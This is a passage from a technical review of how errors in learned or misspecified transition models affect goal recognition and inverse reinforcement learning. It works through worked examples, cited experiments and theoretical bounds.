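| Goal A, learned model | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Goal B, learned model | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Let $\Delta_g$ be the extra cost for goal $g$, and take $\exp(-\Delta_g)$ as a simple likelihood. If both goals are equally likely at first, the true dynamics give goal A a probability of

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-2}} = 0.88, \qquad\text{and the learned model gives it}\qquad \frac{e^{-1.5}}{e^{-1.5}+e^{-1}} = 0.38 .$$

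The observer now believes that the agent is probably going to B. Through model exploitation, the planner found an impossible shortcut to the true goal, and because the agent did not take it, the agent seems to have a different goal.

The logarithm of the odds shows which errors matter:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid O)}{P(B \mid O)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \Delta_B - \Delta_A .$$

An error that adds the same amount to both extra costs cancels. If the model had added 1.5 to each, goal A would still have a probability of 0.88. In the example, the errors are $+1.5$ for A and $-1$ for B, so they lower the log-odds of A by 2.5, from 2 to $-0.5$. Errors can also cancel within a single goal, because the extra cost is the difference between the costs of two routes. If the model overestimates the cost of the first few steps, the extra cost doesn't change as long as both routes include those steps.

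The cancellation is exact only for this likelihood. Under mirroring's formula, matching errors of 0 and 2 give the first goal a probability of 0.75, and adding 1.5 to both lowers it to 0.64. The ranking stays the same, but the observer becomes less certain. Under the exponential likelihood, an error that doubles every cost makes the observer more certain, raising the probability of A in the example from 0.88 to 0.98. Some recognisers avoid this by using the ratio of the two costs instead of their difference. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which the ratio ranked goals similarly to the difference.

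Further observations can outweigh an error of constant size. If the agent walks through the door and the true extra cost for B rises to 6, the same shift of 2.5 still leaves A with a probability of 0.97. A wrong model is therefore most harmful early on, when an observer who wants to help the agent or get out of its way most needs to know its goal.

### Recognition with a learned model of linear motion

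Pereira and colleagues tested both methods on three navigation tasks with linear dynamics and quadratic costs: a particle on a line, one vehicle on a plane, and two vehicles on a plane. For each task they recorded 50,000 transitions, from 500 trajectories of 100 steps, and trained a network with one hidden layer. The squared errors of the three networks were 0.000045, 0.00017 and 0.0000096, and the team considered the models very high quality.

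Each task had 30 recognition problems, each with about five candidate goals. The observer saw 5% or 10% of the states on the agent's path. The table gives the true positive rate, which is essentially how often the method ranked the true goal first. The "online" rate averages over the judgements made after each observation, and the "offline" rate counts only the judgement after the last one.

| Method and states observed | True dynamics, online | Learned model, online | True dynamics, offline | Learned model, offline |
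|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, 5% | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Mirroring, 10% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Cost difference, 5% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Cost difference, 10% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

After the first of five observations, mirroring scored 0.44 with the true dynamics but only 0.24 with the learned model, barely above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five goals. Doubling the number of observations did little to close the gap.

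The structure of mirroring may be one reason for the loss. Each piece of the observation plan starts from a state the agent was actually in, as in replanning, but the ideal plan is a single 100-step rollout that no observation corrects. Pereira and colleagues trained on one-step error alone and left open whether a training loss that counts accumulated error would help.

Model error may not explain the whole drop, because the planning software changed along with the model. The team planned with the true dynamics using a planner that takes a symbolic description, and with the learned model using an earlier implementation that takes a neural network. Both ran for the same number of optimisation steps, but one may have found better plans. A simple control would be to give the earlier implementation a network whose weights reproduce the true dynamics exactly, which is possible for a linear system.

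The comparison also favours the true dynamics because the planner that used the symbolic description apparently generated the observed trajectories too, so the observer may have shared the agent's planning habits as well as its dynamics. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) show how much such habits can matter in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*. They generated five different plans for each goal in a set of standard symbolic problems and tested a recogniser that looks for intermediate steps every plan must include. In one block-stacking example with half of the actions visible, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. With 10% of the actions visible, precision fell from 81% to 13% when a goal counted as recognised only if all five plans led to the right answer. With every action visible, this requirement lowered precision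 only from 95% to 93%.

The results for cost differences are weak evidence about model error, since the method did almost as badly with the true dynamics. Pereira and colleagues traced the failure to poorly optimised plans. The method subtracts the costs of two plans, and stopping the optimiser early changed the two costs by different amounts, sometimes reversing the sign of the difference. With 3,000 optimisation steps instead of 300 on a few problems, the method matched mirroring and sometimes did better, but it took about ten times as long. Even with 300 steps, a recognition problem took about 18 minutes with mirroring and 27 with cost differences.

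A lower squared error did not reliably mean a smaller loss of accuracy either. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020), the learned model's squared error was largest for the one-vehicle task and smallest for the two-vehicle task. With 10% of states observed, using the learned model reduced mirroring's offline score from 1.00 to 0.57 for one vehicle and from 0.90 to 0.77 for two. With 5% observed, however, wrong goals ranked first more often with the learned model for two vehicles than for one. Each task had only 30 problems, so this reversal could be due to chance.

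### Nonlinear motion and corrupted costs

Pereira's thesis adds two nonlinear tasks, in which an agent moves through two- or three-dimensional space and slips near the centre. The learned models had squared errors of 0.0000068 and 0.000051, similar to those in the linear tasks, but plans were only 20 steps long. These are mirroring's offline scores:

| States observed | True dynamics | Learned model |
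|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ten observed states, the learned model performed no worse than the true one here, whereas in the linear tasks a gap of 0.24 remained. Pereira suggests that the shorter horizon gave errors fewer steps in which to accumulate. This is plausible, but ten states also cover half of a 20-step path and only a tenth of a 100-step one. The nonlinear tests also had about four candidate goals instead of five. They included only 20 problems, so the gap of 0.15 with one observed state comes from three problems.

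In *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020) deliberately corrupted a correct model by adding a random amount between 0 and 10 to the cost of either a fifth of its transitions or all of them. Their agents moved through 16-by-16 grid maps from the game StarCraft, each with five candidate goals. One recogniser used a fixed formula by Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardiña, which compares the cost of reaching each goal from the agent's latest position with the cost from its starting position. Another used a neural network that received the change in remaining cost after every step and learned from examples how to weigh these changes.

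The network handled the corrupted costs better than the formula did. Duhamel and colleagues believe that it learned to adapt to the errors. They also tried a version that replaced planned costs with straight-line distances, which the corruption could not affect because calculating them requires no transition model. Random errors of this kind are probably easier to tolerate than a learned model's errors. Independent errors partly average out along a route, while a consistent error, such as the halved movements that DINO-WM learned on Wall, affects every step in the same direction.

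### Recognition without a transition model

Many recent recognisers infer an agent's goal without using a transition model. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, explains that the model can be replaced with either an estimate of action values or a policy for each goal. The recogniser then checks how closely the agent's actions match those each policy would have produced.

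GRAQL, a method from 2022, learns a table of action values for each goal and therefore needs discrete states. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaces the tables with neural policies in a method called DRACO. For each observed state $s_t$, DRACO samples an action from the policy $\pi_g$ for goal $g$ and measures its distance to the action $a_t$ that the agent took. The average distance over all observations determines the likelihood of the goal. Errors can't compound from one step to the next because every comparison starts from an observed state.

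This makes recognition fast. DRACO took about 0.12 seconds per problem on small grid worlds, compared with two seconds for Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method. When the observer saw only 10% of the path, which method was more accurate depended on the grid. On a grid with lava, the planner-based method had an F-score of 0.87 and DRACO 0.60 (the F-score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On an open grid with two goals, DRACO scored 1.00 and the planner-based method 0.67.

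The planner's lower score on the open grid may not reflect a mistake. If all shortest routes are equally likely, an agent there can take six of its nine steps before an observer can tell the goals apart. Under that assumption, the planner was right to give both goals the same probability. DRACO may have scored higher because its policies favoured the same shortest routes as the observed agents, which had been trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

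DRACO still needs a simulator to train its policies. As with other trained policies, errors in a learned simulator can end up in the policies' weights, and a new goal requires new training.

A single policy that takes the goal as an input would avoid the retraining, but it can fail badly. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, compared both designs on continuous tasks. In a maze with four rooms, DRACO's accuracy with separate policies rose from 56% to 87% as the visible part of the path grew from the first 30% to all of it. With one shared policy, accuracy stayed at 22%, as would happen if the policy had learned to ignore its goal input. On a robot arm, however, the shared policy identified 98% of goals from complete paths. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound*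 (2026) extends the shared design to groups of agents, using one network to score every candidate combination of team and goal.

### Learning how the agent really behaves

Even a perfect transition model describes only what an agent can do, so an observer must still make assumptions about how the agent chooses. People often have habits that are not optimal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the shop through a park, although another route is just as short. If this person sets off in a different direction, they are probably going somewhere else, but a recogniser that treats all shortest routes alike cannot infer this.

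GRAIL learns one policy per goal by imitating recorded behaviour. The simplest version is ordinary supervised learning and needs no simulator. To recognise a goal, it computes

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\pi_g(s_t)-a_t\big\|^2$$

for each candidate and picks the highest score. In a grid world where agents had fixed preferences among equally short routes, GRAIL identified every goal after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. GRAQL's F-score was between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers chose the preferences to differ from those GRAQL had learned, so the test proves that habits can defeat a recogniser but not how often they do.

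When agents made unnecessary turns, simple imitation scored 0.84 and GRAQL scored 0.57, with six goals and 30% of the path visible. When agents took shortest paths without a built-in preference, GRAQL scored 0.87 and simple imitation 0.79, though a more elaborate form of imitation reached 0.92. Each score is an average over only ten recognition tasks, and results varied widely between tasks.

GRAIL needs a set of recordings for every candidate goal, with seven in the grid world and 150 for a robot arm. Elhadad and colleagues did not test what happens when the dynamics change. If someone locks a door, an observer with a transition model can correct that one fact and plan again for every goal. Until someone recorded new behaviour and retrained GRAIL's policies, they would still predict that the agent will use the door.

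## Inferring rewards when the transition model is wrong

Goal recognition needs a list of candidate goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. An engineer can give this reward function to a planner or use it to study what the agent wants. The observer sees only states and actions, and needs a transition model to work out which rewards would make those actions worthwhile.

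Most methods assume that agents choose better actions more often. A common version is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} .$$

The observer looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. But the actions depend on the reward only through $Q$, which also depends on the transition model, so an error in the reward can hide an error in the transition model, and vice versa.

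Suppose a person can have coffee at a nearby café, which is worth 2, or walk to a favourite café that is open half the time. Coffee there is worth 6 and a wasted walk is worth 0, so the walk is worth 3 on average. This is 1 more than the nearby café, and the difference leads the person to walk on 73% of days. An observer knows what the nearby café is worth, but has a transition model in which the favourite café is open 75% of the time. To explain the same 73%, the observer must conclude that coffee at the favourite café is worth 4, since $0.75 \times 4 = 3$. This reward fits the choices as well as the true one, however many days the observer records.

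The wrong probability and the wrong reward cancel as long as the observer uses them together to predict this choice. They stop cancelling if the favourite café opens a second branch that everyone knows is open 40% of the time. Walking there is worth 2.4 to the person, more than going to the nearby café, but the observer still uses the wrong reward, so it calculates 1.6 and predicts that the person will usually stay close to home.

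A reward that can depend freely on the state and action can absorb any error in the transition model. To reproduce the behaviour with a wrong model $\hat p$, the observer keeps $Q$ the same and solves for the reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'\mid s,a) - \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s') .$$

The correction is the product of probability error and value from the simulation lemma, with the sign reversed. If the observer knows the favourite coffee is worth 6 and estimates the cost of the walk instead, the inferred cost is $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$, although the walk costs nothing. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for several agents. For every reward compatible with the true system, some reward compatible with the estimated system differs from it by at most $\gamma\sum_{s'}|V(s')(p-\hat p)|$, plus a term for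 errors in the estimated policy. The bound guarantees that such a reward exists, but an algorithm may find a different one.

In this example the observer is wrong about the café, but the person could be wrong instead. If the person believes the café is open 75% of the time but the true figure is 50%, an observer who uses the true figure will infer that a coffee worth 4 is worth 6. Even if both have the right figure, a third error can occur when someone uses the inferred reward in a place where the same actions have different effects.

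### When the observer's model is wrong

An observer with only a fixed set of recordings has to learn the transition model from them. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, combine such a model with a penalty for uncertain predictions, like the one in MOPO. Their method uses expert trajectories and a larger set of transitions from other behaviour:

1. Train an ensemble of transition models on the transitions, and compute a penalty from its uncertainty.
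2. Improve a policy inside the model, using the current reward estimate plus the penalty.
3. Draw one expert trajectory, and roll out the policy in the model.
4. Change the reward function to raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the rollout. Return to step 2.

The method cannot maximise the likelihood $L$ of the expert's actions directly, because the expert acted in the real system and the policy acts in the model. It maximises a substitute $\hat L$, which differs from $L$ by

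$$L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_\theta(s')\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the reward function, $V_\theta$ is the policy's value in the model and $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy. The model therefore has to be accurate only where the expert goes. For finite systems, Zeng and colleagues prove that with enough transitions for every state-action pair the expert visits, the estimated reward has a likelihood within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any point where their search settles has this property.

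This guarantee applies to the likelihood and, through it, to the policy. If some reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly in the penalised model, the recovered policy will be close to the expert's in the states the expert visits. The inferred reward may still be wrong, because different rewards can produce the same policy. The policy depends only on the sum of reward and penalty, so the method may add reward to offset a penalty on something the expert does.

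Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The table shows the average return as a share of the expert's for three sets of transition data. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training, and the "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data.

| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Best competing method |
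|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| Walker2d | 74% | 74% | 78% | 59% |
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% | 88% to 95% |

As the theory predicts, the method got its best results with the medium-expert data, which cover the expert's states most fully. On Hopper it never came first, and with medium data it did worse than all three competitors, including plain imitation of the expert's actions.

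However, returns measure the policy, and a good policy does not prove that the inferred reward is right. To test the reward more directly, the team used the reward inferred from the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on them. This policy performed about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data. The inferred reward was therefore useful beyond the data it came from, though the robot and its dynamics stayed the same.

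When part of the state is hidden, learning rewards from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories still depends on a transition model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that uses its model to estimate the hidden part. Errors in these estimates add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the statistical error that more comparisons would reduce.

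### When the demonstrator's beliefs are wrong

An observer with a correct transition model can also infer the wrong reward if the demonstrator has mistaken beliefs about how actions affect the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that people underestimate the effects of inertia. A person who steers badly for this reason may seem to have wanted to end up where they did.

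Their method first learns the person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose rewards are known. It infers these beliefs from the person's actions, because ordinary regression on the recorded next states would estimate the true dynamics instead. The method fits a separate $Q$ function for each task and one transition model for all of them. It maximises the likelihood of the actions, with a penalty that keeps each $Q$ consistent with the shared model and the known reward. The observer then uses the learned model, in place of the true dynamics, to infer rewards on new tasks.

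One known task is usually not enough to infer a person's transition model. If the person is always trying to reach the same target, a model in which every action leads straight to the target fits any behaviour. Using several tasks with different targets rules out that model. Another remedy is to assume that the person expects each action to have an effect that some action really has, as if they had mixed up the buttons.

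In a simulated grid world where the demonstrator had wrong beliefs, standard IRL failed to learn the reward, while learning the demonstrator's beliefs first and then using them in IRL recovered it accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The model they fitted to the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with the players' tendency to crash as if they underestimated gravity. To assist the players, the researchers used this model to compute where each player apparently expected an action to take the craft, then substituted the action that would come closest to producing that result in the real game. With this assistance, players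 landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the model captured what the players believed. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, and the assisted craft flew 30% more slowly on average, which might help any player. The study inferred where players wanted to go next, not a reward function. The belief models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues think larger models would need better constraints.

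Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't in general infer both a person's reward and how the person turns rewards into actions. A method must therefore either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from further data, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues infer rewards and beliefs together under the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally according to its beliefs and that a few physical parameters describe both the beliefs and the reward. They train one network to act well for every setting of these parameters, then search for the setting that best explains the observed actions. The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents that met these assumptions, in a task modelled on an animal experiment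 about catching fireflies.

### When the reward is used under different dynamics

A learner's dynamics may differ from the expert's, as when a car learns from recordings of another car with different brakes. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. The reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a state depends on the dynamics. The learner looks for a reward whose policy visits each state as often as the expert did, while choosing actions as randomly as that requirement allows.

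Let $d$ be the largest $L_1$ distance between the expert's and the learner's transition probabilities. Compared with learning from an expert that has the learner's own dynamics, the value lost is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and 1% of the probability in a different place, this comes to 198, while no two policies can differ by more than 200.

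A small example shows how the loss arises. An expert can choose a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or a bad state, which gives −1. The expert always chooses the good state but ends up in the bad one 10% of the time. The learner always reaches the state it chooses. To match how often the expert visits each state, it has to choose the bad state 10% of the time, which lowers its value from 99 to 79.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Viano and colleagues use this example to argue that their bound is tight. The loss grows in proportion to $d$, but at this $\gamma$ it is a hundred times smaller than the bound.

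In this example, the inferred reward still ranks the good state above the bad one. A planner that maximised this reward would always choose the good state, so the loss comes from copying the expert's visits.

The remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time in the example, its moves account for the expert's slips, and the learner can always choose the good state. In four grid worlds and a task with coloured objects, standard IRL performed worse as the expert's dynamics diverged from the learner's, while the robust version stayed close to the best possible policy. The robust version also did better than a standard method in a continuous navigation task. When the expert's dynamics were less noisy, it sometimes did slightly worse, because it guarded against slips that rarely occurred.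 The main comparisons use the best of four opponent strengths, and an engineer would need a rough estimate of the mismatch to choose the strength.

Even an observer with a perfect transition model may infer a reward that gives the wrong optimal policies in an environment with different transitions. If a door is always locked during the demonstrations, the agent's behaviour contains no information about the reward for passing through it. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies after the transition function changes.

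*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result under narrower conditions. It shows that when an expert's behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the reward that fits the behaviour. The result does not cover experts who always take the best action, because only the randomness in an expert's choices reveals how much better one action is than another.

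### How much a small error can matter

In the café example, an error of 0.25 in a probability made the inferred reward a third too low. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that any error in the transition function, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies. However, they presumed that a nearly correct function would lead to similar policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. They prove that if the transition function is wrong at all, the standard models of behavior can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

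An example adapted from theirs shows why. On a grid that wraps around at the edges, an agent that chooses "right" moves straight right 99% of the time and slips diagonally to the right 1% of the time. The other three directions work in the same way. Consider two rewards:

| Reward | Straight right | Diagonally right | Average for choosing "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 199 | 1 |

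Moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and straight moves up or down give nothing. Each action has the same average reward under A and B, so the agent behaves identically under both. On a grid without slips, reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left. An observer whose model leaves out the 1% of slips cannot tell from the behaviour which reward is the true one.

This result is compatible with the earlier formula, in which a small transition error changes the reward only slightly if values are moderate. The formula identifies one nearby reward that fits the data, but the theorem shows that rewards far from the true one may fit just as well, and a worst-case guarantee must cover all of them. Reward B is odd because it assigns 199 to an accident, and it would have to assign about twice as much if slips were half as common. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set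 of possible rewards might rule out such cases, provided the true reward stays in the set.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that the error stays bounded under two conditions. The data must identify a single best reward, and the policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This often holds, but the paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which it fails. If $\Delta_p$ is the largest $L_1$ distance between the dynamics the demonstrator plans with and those the observer assumes, combining two of their results gives

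$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{c\,(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_p ,$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. The bound is on the squared error, so halving $\Delta_p$ lowers the bound on the error itself by only 29%. It is also very loose over long horizons because of the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$.

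The three papers also contain results about the model of behaviour, which relates rewards to actions. These hold even when the observer knows the transition function exactly:

| Paper | Wrong transition function | Wrong model of behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, 2023 | Any error removes the guarantee of the right optimal policies | Misjudging how random the agent's choices are does no harm; assuming a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error |
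| Skalse and Abate, 2024 | Any error removes the guarantee of a distance below 0.5 | Nearly opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies |
| Hong and colleagues, 2022 | Under the two conditions, squared error grows at most in proportion to the transition error | With continuous actions, a tiny change in the demonstrator's policy can cause a very large error |

Hong and colleagues obtain their negative result by changing the demonstrator's policy at exactly the recorded actions, a change they consider unlikely in practice. In their experiments with simulated demonstrators, small errors in the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics led to only small errors in the inferred reward. The demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in three grid worlds, and misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft in Lunar Lander. With data from ten human players, a more accurate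 model of the players also gave a more accurate reward, but this test varied the model of behaviour and not the dynamics.

In all these experiments the observer had to infer only one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not have inferred anything like reward B. A neural network that can assign a separate reward to every transition could infer such a reward, and these experiments do not show how large its errors would be.
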